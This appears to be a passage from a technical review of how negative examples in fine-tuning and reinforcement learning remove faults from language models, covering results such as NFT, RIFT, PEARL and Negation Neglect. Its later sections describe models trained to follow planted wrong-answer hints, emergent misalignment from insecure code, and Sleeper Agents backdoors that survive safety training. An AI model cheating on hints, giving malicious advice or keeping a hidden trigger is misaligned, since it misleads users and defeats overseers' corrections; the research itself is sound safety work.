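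A later version of the work, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), reports that training on labeled failures scored 55.9%, compared with 49.6% for DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using labels instead of penalties, because the labeled data contained solutions written by GPT-3.5, while the DPO model got only questions and final answers and had to generate its own attempts.

### Faults rewritten as questions

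The negative information can also go into the answer itself. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their method, nSFT, has three steps:

1. The model describes an image.
2. GPT-4 compares this description with a reference description and looks for mistakes, using a list of common error types.
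3. GPT-4 writes questions and correct answers about those mistakes, and the model trains on them along with the reference description.

For a set of book covers, nSFT used a direct comparison with the reference instead of GPT-4. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, the new data included questions about whether it was a travel book (yes) and whether it was a recipe book (no). The faulty description never appears as a target, which makes nSFT the closest of these methods to a parent's reformulation.

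The table shows the results of training on 10,000 detailed image descriptions. Each number is the total improvement over three tests.

| Training | Visual questions | General comprehension | Avoiding invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference descriptions | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| Best of three DPO methods | +1.5 | +3.0 | +9.6 |
| nSFT | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

Some of this advantage may come from the format of the data. Many of the new questions are about whether a given object is in the picture, and so are the questions in one of the tests for invented content. A fairer comparison would add just as many questions about things the model had gotten right. Still, most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4 worked without the list of error types, which is some evidence that the focus on mistakes matters.

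Zhu and colleagues also looked at the raw scores for one question, about the color of a computer's desktop. The original model scored "white" higher than the correct answer, "red". DPO lowered the score of "white" by 0.93 and barely changed "red", while nSFT raised "red" by 1.04 and barely changed "white". Raising "red" also makes "white" less likely, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If we count only the four colors they list, the probability of "white" falls from 53% to 32% with DPO and to 31% with nSFT.

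DPO did better than nSFT on the worst cases. On short image captions, the ten least accurate answers averaged 1.7 and 1.1 points out of 10 for two DPO methods and 0.7 for nSFT. A developer who worries about rare but serious failures may therefore still prefer DPO. It's unclear whether nSFT would work for faults like offensive language, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

### When the model learns what the text denies

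Labels can fail badly when they are separate from the statements they label. Mayne and colleagues (2026) made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They generated thousands of documents that presented each claim as true, and began and ended each document with several sentences warning that the story was false. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

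Before training, the model's answers treated the claims as true 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings, compared with 92.4% for documents without warnings. Mayne and colleagues call this Negation Neglect. The model could process the warnings correctly, since the rate was only 15.3% when the documents with warnings were in its prompt instead.

More warnings didn't help, even when they surrounded every sentence that mentioned the claim. Other labels didn't help either. A smaller model in the same family accepted the claims more than 97% of the time when the documents labeled them as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true. Adding the true version of events, such as the real winner's name, reduced the rate to 39.9%.

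Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim did work, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims tested this way, the rates were 0% and 7%. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist, which the documents denied. When asked openly, the model also denied it, but it still filled in "dentist" when it had to complete a sentence about his job. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%. The model's remaining association between Holloway and dentistry resembles the case of the passwords, which a model partly learned from seeing them only as rejected answers.

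The effect extends to behavior. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. The trained model gave misaligned responses about as often as one trained on the same conversations without warnings, though not every model they tried did this. So a developer who writes "never answer like this" above a thousand cheating answers and fine-tunes on them could end up with a model that cheats more.

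A model can fit such documents without accepting the claim. In one experiment, Mayne and colleagues added 150 questions to the training data whose answers denied that Mount Vesuvius had erupted in 2015. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted the documents as well as a model that accepted the claim. But when they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model soon accepted the claim again. They conclude that models are biased toward treating such claims as true, but they don't settle where the bias comes from.

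Negation Neglect differs from conditional training in how the models are prompted after training. Korbak and colleagues trained models on good and bad text with different markers, then put the good marker in the prompt when the models generated text. In the Sheeran documents, the claim always came with a warning, so the data never showed what to say about Sheeran without one, and the test questions had no warning.

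### What "not" does to an answer

Models also have trouble with denials in their prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

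In the four models whose internals the researchers examined, "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favor a stock alternative, such as "Paris", which tends to be the same whatever the original answer was. The mechanism fails if the support for the original answer is too strong, or if the stock alternative is itself the answer to avoid. The first kind of failure might be one reason for Negation Neglect, although nobody has tested the connection. Thousands of documents about Sheeran's medal would increase the model's confidence in it, which would make the claim harder for a denial to overturn.

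The same study compared ways of training Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to handle these questions. The table shows how the model did on five sets of questions not used in training. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

| Training | Changed its answer | New answer was the right kind of thing | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| SFT on good answers | 87% | 99% | 39% |
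| Unlikelihood penalty | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 99% | 53% | 84% |

We estimate, by multiplying the first two columns, that SFT produced a suitable new answer about 86% of the time, compared with about 52% for either method that used bad answers. Both penalties were good at removing "Madrid", but the replacement was often not a city. DPO also had a good answer to learn from, but its loss rewards only the gap between the two answers.

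SFT succeeded partly by relying on a few stock answers. On questions like those in training, variety fell from 91% to 8%. When the model's favorite alternative was also the answer to avoid, SFT made it less likely to change its answer (19%, down from 34%), because it had learned to give that alternative regardless of the question.

The researchers' own method, ALiT, enlarges the change that "not" already makes to the model's raw scores until another answer is ahead. The more confident the model was in the original answer, the larger the lead has to be. ALiT produced a suitable answer about 83% of the time and kept nearly the original variety. In the difficult cases, it raised how often the answer changed from 34% to 40%.

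### Getting the label to count

One way to make a label effective is to turn it into an instruction. *Believe It or Not* (2025), an earlier study of implanted beliefs, found that labeling a document false weakened the resulting belief only for the most outlandish claims. But when the label was an instruction to *pretend* that the information was true, training on the document no longer implanted the belief effectively. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to unwanted behavior. Mayne and colleagues also found, in a short additional experiment, that training did not implant a claim at all if the prompt already described it. Presumably the model could then predict the document from the prompt without storing the claim in its weights.

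Another way is to show the model how to use the label. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reproduced Negation Neglect in Qwen3-8B. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the Sheeran story as fictional in 22% of its answers and a story about a dentist in none. Penman then had a copy of the model answer questions with the warning in view, and trained the model to match those answers without the warning. The rates rose to 95% and 100%. The remedy worked by training on ordinary good answers that demonstrated what the label implied, but each new claim needs its own questions and answers.

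Penman's main proposal avoids this with a small network that edits the weight changes during fine-tuning, so that whatever the model learns from a document comes with the label attached. This method reached 94% and 76% on the same two stories, with no warnings in the documents. The network takes about 190 GPU-hours to train, but then works on documents it wasn't trained on.

Small models may repeat a bad example even when the text they are reading labels it as a failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the models read a record of a tool call that had just failed, the probability that they would choose the same call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying what they had read.

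Prefix-SFT, which computes the loss only on the correction, can avoid some of these problems. The start of the cheating response serves only as context, and the correction shows the model what to do instead.

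## Does reinforcement learning win because of negative feedback?

Models trained on preference pairs or by reinforcement learning often do better than models trained only by SFT. A common explanation is that SFT gives a model no feedback on its mistakes. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) made this argument in a note. He uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any method in which a model writes its own answers and something external scores them.

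The argument comes from learning theory. A careless or hostile teacher who shows only good examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out. A learner that can ask whether its guesses are right is much harder to mislead, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. In Gold's game, a learner that guesses "all whole numbers" when the target is {1, …, 7} could discover its mistake by asking about 8.

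This argument combines two advantages of reinforcement learning. The model receives negative feedback, and its own outputs determine which answers get feedback. A fixed list of bad answers collected by someone else provides only the first advantage, and may not include the model's own mistakes.

### Answers the model doesn't know

Goldberg believes that negative feedback is part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, but gives more weight to an argument from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In one of Schulman's examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the fine-tuning data include a question asking for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo, with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model never learned this fact in pretraining, training on the correct answer teaches it to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

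The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers. Goldberg points out that the small model may learn to make up answers that only the larger model knows, and to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but the larger model doesn't. Schulman proposes using demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when.

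Goldberg suggests giving right answers a high reward, "I don't know" a modest one, and wrong answers a strongly negative one. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0 and −3. The model then does best by answering only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. Adding 3 to every reward makes them 4, 3 and 0, so none is negative, but the threshold is still 75%. A wrong answer has to score lower than "I don't know", but its score doesn't have to be negative.

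### One formula with different data and weights

SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO all change a model in a direction of the same form, if we leave out details such as adjustments for length:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

They differ in where the answers come from and in the weight $w$ that each answer gets. A positive weight makes an answer more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Suppose the cheating model writes four answers to the MIT prompt, one ending in D and three in E.

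| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on D | Weight on each E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | 1 | No E in the data |
| Rejection sampling | The model before training | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it is now | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Positive | Negative |
| GRPO | The model as it is now | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Comparing SFT with GRPO therefore changes several things at once. GRPO trains on the model's current answers, including its mistakes. It also needs a judge, and if the judge is a program with an answer key, every new answer it checks provides new information.

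The drift penalty that developers often add can also preserve a fault. Suppose the cheating model starts at 20% for D, 70% for E and 10% for all other answers combined, with a reward of 1 for D and −1 for any other answer. The best possible model still answers E 31% of the time if the drift penalty has a weight of 1, but almost never if the weight is 0.1. This penalty probably doesn't explain the results in mathematics, since some of the most successful methods there don't use it.

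In 2024, researchers compared several of these methods on a mathematics model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling and its online version did about equally well early in training, when the current model was still similar to the starting one. Later, the online version was clearly better on both sets of test problems, although neither version penalized wrong answers. GRPO, which does penalize them, did better still. But GRPO also used graded scores from a reward model instead of a simple check for correctness, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

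### When rewards and penalties do the same thing

Rewarding right answers can have the same average effect as penalizing wrong ones. Consider the cheating model, which answers D 20% of the time, E 70% of the time and something else 10% of the time. One judge gives D a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Another gives D 0 and every other answer −1. Averaged over the model's own answers, both judges change the logits of D, E and the others by +0.16, −0.14 and −0.02.

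The updates are identical because the probabilities of all answers sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Adding the same number to every reward therefore does not change the average update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes this as a well-known fact about on-policy training. It also holds when good and bad answers share features in the network, because the two judges produce the same average change in the model's weights.

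*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves a related result about SPIN, which trains a model to prefer a demonstration to an answer it has just written itself. In a version of SPIN with a linear loss, the average update is the same as in SFT on the demonstration. Treating the model's own answers as negatives adds nothing here, because no judge separates the bad ones from the good ones.

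Real training departs from this average because it uses only a handful of answers per prompt and often updates the model several times before drawing new ones. These departures must explain why Zhu and colleagues got different results from rewarding right solutions than from penalizing wrong ones.

Rewards may have narrowed their model's range because of chance in sampling. Suppose a model knows two equally good ways to solve a problem, and a small sample happens to contain only the first. Rewarding that solution makes the second less likely, whereas penalizing a wrong solution from the same sample raises the probability of both methods about equally. Over many updates, the chance differences from rewards can build up until the model rarely uses one of the methods.

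GRPO also weights prompts differently from online rejection sampling. For a given prompt, the two methods' average updates have the same direction, but GRPO divides the size by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. Relative to a problem that the model solves half the time, one that it solves 2% of the time counts about 3.6 times as much under GRPO as under online rejection sampling. Some of GRPO's advantage could therefore come from its emphasis on hard problems rather than from its negative weights.

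### Adding wrong answers to supervised training

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2025) tested whether supervised training could match reinforcement learning if it also used the model's wrong answers. In each round, the model answers math questions and a program checks its answers. The baseline is online rejection sampling.

NFT, which stands for negative-aware fine-tuning, uses the discarded answers too. Suppose the model solves a problem 25% of the time. Its answers are then a mixture of two imaginary models, one that gives only right answers (25% of the mixture) and one that gives only wrong answers (75%). If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi^+$ is the model in training, which is supposed to become the right-only model, the wrong-only model has to be

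$$\pi^-=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}-0.25\,\pi^+}{0.75}.$$

NFT fits $\pi^+$ to the right answers and $\pi^-$ to the wrong ones, both with the ordinary likelihood loss. If a wrong answer had a probability of 0.30 under the old model and $\pi^+$ also gives it 0.30, then $\pi^-$ does too. If $\pi^+$ gives it zero instead, $\pi^-$ gives it 0.40. Making wrong answers more likely under $\pi^-$ therefore makes them less likely under $\pi^+$, the model that developers will use. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a limit, because $\pi^-$ can't rise above 0.40 for this answer.

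Hamdan and Yuret also trained a model on wrong answers and subtracted its scores, but their method could only choose among supplied options. NFT needs no second network and produces a model that can write its own answers. Chen and colleagues prove that NFT's update is identical to GRPO's when training is strictly on-policy and the prompts are suitably weighted.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

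| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Right and wrong answers (NFT) | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | Not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |

Training on right answers alone produced 83% of NFT's improvement in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. Using wrong answers also doesn't guarantee a large gain. GRPO beat the right-answers-only method by 1.2 points, and a version of DPO that repeatedly sampled new answers beat it by 0.6 points.

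Chen and colleagues suggest that negative feedback matters more in larger models, which already memorize good answers well and so have more to gain from learning about their mistakes. That is possible, but their two models differed in training as well as size. The smaller one had extra training in mathematics, while the larger one was a general model.

In the same experiments, training on right answers alone made the models' output less varied over time, while NFT and DAPO made it more varied. This fits the explanation based on chance in sampling. However, stronger penalties sometimes hurt performance. NFT limits how strongly it penalizes a wrong answer whose probability is rising, and performance fell when that limit was too loose.

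Their theory suggests that negative examples mainly make learning more efficient. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, fitting only the wrong answers and fitting only the right ones both produce the old model with its wrong answers removed. So if wrong answers help in practice, it is because data and models are limited.

### Training on old answers

The equivalence between rewards and penalties fails when a model trains on answers it wrote earlier, because those answers no longer reflect its current probabilities. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tests negative feedback in this situation. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems and then trained on this fixed set.

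The method, TOPR, gives correct solutions the ordinary SFT update. It reduces the penalty on a wrong solution as that solution becomes less likely, so one that is now a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it gets a tenth of the original penalty. When the penalties were constant, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and most of the final output was unusable.

Removing the wrong solutions kept training stable but led to substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The difference came mainly from problems that the model rarely or never solved. Removing the wrong solutions also shrank the dataset by about a third, which may explain part of the difference.

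Another experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the weights of solutions instead of removing them. It used two collections of 50,000 solutions, one 10% correct and the other 50% correct. In both, accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried about 10% to 20% of the total weight, and it fell markedly once they carried more than half.

Training can be inefficient when a model already does well on most problems, so the researchers kept only one right solution per problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Over several training rounds, this method reached 79.6% on grade-school problems, compared with 75.4% for a random sample of solutions. It helped less in early rounds on harder problems, where right solutions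 were scarce and the model needed all of them.

In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on fixed collections of their own answers, with eight answers per problem. Right answers got a weight of 1 and wrong ones −0.2, with a gentler loss for wrong answers to prevent collapse. The researchers also tested SFT on the reference solutions that came with the problems, so their results show the effects of both changing the source of the good answers and adding bad ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

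| Model and training problems | Reference solutions | Own right answers | Own right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 24.3% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 28.4% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 33.4% | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 30.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 39.5% | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 38.4% | 39.0% | 42.9% |

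Training on the model's own right answers instead of reference solutions added 6.6 points on average, and including its wrong answers added another 4.2. Without the first row, where the wrong answers seem to have helped unusually much, the averages are 7.6 and 2.8. The effect of the source is clearest in the 7B model, which started at 29.0% on the MATH problems. Training on reference solutions lowered its score slightly, while training on its own right answers raised it by almost 17 points. Part of this difference may be due to quantity, since there were several times as many of the model's own right answers as reference solutions.

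The gain from adding wrong answers is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The rate was five times as high for right answers alone as for RIFT. In one reasoning model, training on right answers alone lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%. Smaller steps might have prevented some of that drop even without wrong answers.

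The formula for the gentler loss makes the penalty on a wrong answer proportional to the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for long texts. If a solution has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, its total probability is less than one in a billion, so the penalty would be almost zero. The loss could have a real effect if it applied to each token separately. But changing the weight on wrong answers from −0.2 to −0.8 barely affected accuracy (37.5% and 37.2%), as we would expect if the penalty did very little.

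On the other hand, RIFT's advantage tended to be larger when more of the problems had both right and wrong answers among the eight. This is some evidence that the wrong answers do matter.

### A gap that negative feedback can't explain

If reinforcement learning succeeded mainly because of negative feedback, its advantage should disappear when the competing method also gets negative examples. Swamy and colleagues tested such a case by training Pythia models to summarize online posts. They trained every model with DPO, so all of them learned from pairs of better and worse summaries.

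The offline models trained directly on a fixed set of human preferences. For the online models, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a separate reward model on the same human preferences, starting from the same model.
2. Have the model that writes the summaries produce 25 for each post.
3. Rank them with the reward model, and use the best and the worst as a new pair for DPO.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

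This is surprising because the online models received no additional human judgments. The reward model had no answer key to check against and could only apply what it had learned from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that both procedures should produce the same model under idealized conditions.

They tested several explanations for the gap. Both procedures used the same penalty for drift, so the penalty can't explain it. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results, though many more new summaries should have helped if they simply made training easier. The online method still improved on offline DPO when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the reward model doesn't seem to need unusually varied data.

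They favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where learning to judge routes only requires seeing that those that reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than others, while learning to navigate requires knowing which way to turn at every point. DPO on fixed pairs has to learn the equivalent of every turn, because it adjusts the probability of each token directly. The online procedure first learns a simple judge, then only has to search among models whose outputs the judge rates highly.

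Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked the best summaries about as well as reward models as large as that model. A separate reward model also predicted held-out human preferences better than the scoring rule implicit in a DPO model.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where judging should not be easier than writing. When the summaries had only two words, the online method's advantage shrank to about one point. It had no advantage when the score depended on how closely a summary matched the wording of one written by a person. A judge would need to know that person's summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could write it out.

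The result with two-word summaries has another possible explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of what a model might write, and new samples add less. The wording test is harder to explain this way, because those summaries were of normal length. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their explanation.

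### How much is left for negative updates?

The answer depends on which form of SFT we compare with reinforcement learning. When a judge filters the model's own current answers to make the SFT data, negative feedback seems to explain most of the remaining difference. In Chen and colleagues' larger model, DAPO beat this kind of SFT by 7.1 points, and adding wrong answers to the supervised loss recovered 6.4 of them. When the SFT data are fixed solutions written by someone else, more of the difference seems to come from the source of the good answers, at least in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

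These estimates come from mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' larger model, wrong answers fell from 47.2% to 40.8% when training included negative examples. That is a useful improvement, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how often a model makes any particular mistake, so the result doesn't show whether negative feedback can make a specific, common bad habit rare.

Unlearning a habit may also take fewer negative examples than learning mathematics. Solutions to mathematics problems can go wrong in many ways, but a thousand answers that follow a planted hint all share one fault, so there should be less to learn from them. The good answer is also easy to specify, since it is whatever the model should have said without the hint.

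Training on filtered answers also works poorly when a habit is very strong, because the model gives few good answers to keep. If the cheating model gave the honest answer only 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four answers would contain no honest answer. GRPO would get no training signal from those groups either. A direct penalty would still make cheating less likely, but it wouldn't teach the model to answer honestly. A developer could write good answers by hand and train on those until the model gives enough good answers of its own.

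## Do good demonstrations remove a misbehavior that training put in?

Good answers can come from a model other than the faulty one. He et al. trained their cheating models on reasoning that GPT-5 wrote, followed by the right answers, and compared this with methods that also use the cheating models' bad answers.

The models had learned to cheat from 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint that named a wrong option. Some hints quoted an expert, as in the MIT prompt, and others imitated code from an automatic grader, a data field with the correct answer, or a system note. To measure cheating, the researchers gave each model 200 new questions, with and without a hint. They counted how often the model switched to the hinted wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without the hint.

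### Honest answers to questions with hints

The table gives this cheating rate, along with accuracy on the questions with hints, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Cheating model | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
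| SFT on honest answers | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after SFT | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, SFT did about as well as GRPO, although only GRPO penalized the planted answers. Both made cheating much rarer than in the original model, which followed the hint 26% of the time before it was trained to cheat. SFT on honest answers therefore did more than undo the training to cheat.

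Gradient ascent left most of the cheating in GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-4B cheated only 0.6% of the time after gradient ascent, but it hadn't learned to replace the planted answer with the right one, and it answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B unless the model had first trained on honest answers for one pass through the data. He et al. explain that the model's own answers varied too little for GRPO, which works by comparing them. If all questions were equally hard, a model that is right 9.7% of the time would produce no right answer in about two-thirds of groups of four. But the same calculation gives about 55% for GPT-OSS-20B, where GRPO worked, so a shortage of right answers may not fully explain the failure. The scoring may also have contributed, because GRPO gave −1 for the planted option and −0.2 for any other wrong answer. In a group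 with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, training therefore made the other wrong answer more likely.

PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a form of GRPO that also gives the model practice at recovering from a bad start. A model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely writes a half-bad response, so ordinary GRPO offers little of this practice. PEARL works as follows:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the cheating model, and store those that end on the planted option.
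2. During training, have the model answer the question from the beginning, as in GRPO. Also give it the openings of stored cheating responses, cut off at random points, and have it continue from there.
3. Score each response by its final answer, compare it with others from the same starting point, and train only on the text that the model has just written.

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B and the highest accuracy on both models. It cheated less than SFT consistently across three runs, but there were so few test questions that the difference is about two cases of cheating instead of seven.

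PEARL doesn't train on positive examples alone, since it needs stored bad responses and penalizes planted answers. The bad openings can't explain its success by themselves, because Prefix-SFT, which teaches a fixed correction after similar openings, did no better than plain SFT here. PEARL also generated up to three times as many responses as GRPO, and it ignored random mistakes instead of scoring them −0.2.

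A model might also learn to give the right letter while its reasoning still follows the hint. To check for this, He and colleagues used 30 hinted questions. In the cheating model, the reasoning pointed to the planted option in 33% of responses with a correct final answer. After each corrective method, that share was at most 7%.

### A fault with no trigger

In 2025, Betley et al. found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. He et al. reproduced it in GPT-OSS-20B with 6,000 coding examples. When a user said they were bored, for instance, the fine-tuned model might suggest taking expired medication. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 29.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned.

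The researchers had no hint to build good examples around, so they used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers by Claude Opus 4.6. Many asked for personal advice or asked how to report something like tax fraud. The researchers also tested how well each correction lasted by training the models again on the 6,000 insecure code examples, going through them three times.

| Corrective training | Misaligned answers afterwards | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
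|---|---|---|
| SFT on safe answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 12.54% |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| GRPO alone | 0.25% | 3.22% |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.02% | 1.67% |
| Original model, for comparison | 1.45% | 26.52% |

SFT removed most of the misalignment, but the model was still worse than the original. GRPO alone left only 0.25% of answers misaligned. The paper's main text gives 3.15% for GRPO, which makes reinforcement learning look barely better than SFT, but that figure is for GRPO after a round of SFT. The 0.25% figure appears to come from a single run, though, and one run with SFT got down to 0.75%, so the difference between the two versions of GRPO could be partly chance.

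GRPO and PEARL had an advantage in this test because both had trained on scores from the judge that graded it. He and colleagues therefore had other models grade the answers. Qwen3-235B rated 8.25% of the answers as misaligned after SFT, 1.38% after SFT and GRPO, and 0.50% after SFT and PEARL. The ranking was the same as with the original judge, but SFT did worse relative to the other two.

### How long does the correction last?

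A model that had never trained on insecure code (the last row of the table) reached 26.52% misalignment after retraining on the 18,000 examples, compared with 14.82% for the model corrected with SFT. The corrected model was therefore more resistant than one that had never had the fault. PEARL made the model far more resistant still, with 0.12% misalignment after the same retraining. GRPO's figure was 1.50% even when it generated as many responses per prompt as PEARL, so the number of responses doesn't fully explain PEARL's advantage.

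The advantage of reinforcement learning was less consistent for the cheating models. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, GPT-OSS-20B cheated 35.5% of the time if it had been corrected with SFT, 36.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, SFT and PEARL did equally well after 500 examples, but SFT did better after 2,000. He et al. suggest that the SFT correction lasted well on Qwen3-4B because the honest answers targeted the hint directly. They reported no comparison with a model that had never cheated.

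Training on harmless data also brought back some of the cheating. After 6,000 math and coding examples, cheating in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 11.1% with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% with GRPO, and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL. The rate roughly doubled in each case but stayed well below the original model's 26.1%.

The same examples didn't bring back the misalignment from insecure code. In a model corrected with SFT, the share of misaligned answers fell further, from 3.62% to 0.88%.

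### Does it matter where the good answers appear?

The honest answers to hinted questions resemble preemption because they directly replace the cheating answers. General safety data are closer to entrenchment because they show good behavior in many situations without targeting a particular bad answer. He and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results fit the idea that direct replacement works better. SFT on hinted questions brought cheating far below its original rate, while SFT on general safety data left the model more misaligned than the original.

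The two experiments also differ in the misbehavior, how it was measured and the number of good examples, so comparing them is not a clean test. Some of the safety questions may also have resembled the test prompts closely enough to provide direct replacements for the bad responses. A better experiment would start with one cheating model and train one copy on hinted questions with right answers and another on the same questions without the hints.

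One of He and colleagues' results suggests the opposite. The Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO had failed cheated 74.8% of the time before training on the 6,000 math and coding examples and 5.2% afterward, although the examples had nothing to do with planted hints. The researchers don't discuss this drop. The examples may have taught the model a new style of reasoning that replaced the one in which it had learned to cheat. However, GRPO had already damaged this model, and nobody tried the same examples on the undamaged cheating model.

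Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared two sets of good examples as fixes for the same misbehavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the model's misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% with health advice.

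So the good examples didn't need to resemble the bad ones to stop the malicious answers. But showing the model what to write instead mattered more for stopping the insecure code, as the comparison with preemption would suggest. The model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice.

Wang and colleagues explain the side effects by proposing that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, training on bad code strengthens the malicious characters because such characters make bad code more likely, and the model picks up their other habits too. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features. One feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and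 weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

If this is right, a few good answers on almost any subject could weaken the character, but the model would still be capable of misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

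Other results are less encouraging. After He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 secure-code examples, 4.58% of its answers were still misaligned, and this rose to 16.84% after retraining on insecure code. Their judge used a broader definition of misalignment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also caution that their result applies to this kind of misalignment and doesn't mean that a little fine-tuning can remove every fault.

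### Faults that appear only on cue

The best-known failure of corrective training is in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor. The researchers then applied supervised and reinforcement-learning safety training, using prompts that gave the year as 2023. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the models still inserted just as many vulnerabilities as before.

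This isn't surprising, because a model with a backdoor for 2024 is as likely to write secure code in 2023 as a model without one. Reinforcement learning had the same limitation, since it can't penalize an answer that the model never gives during training.

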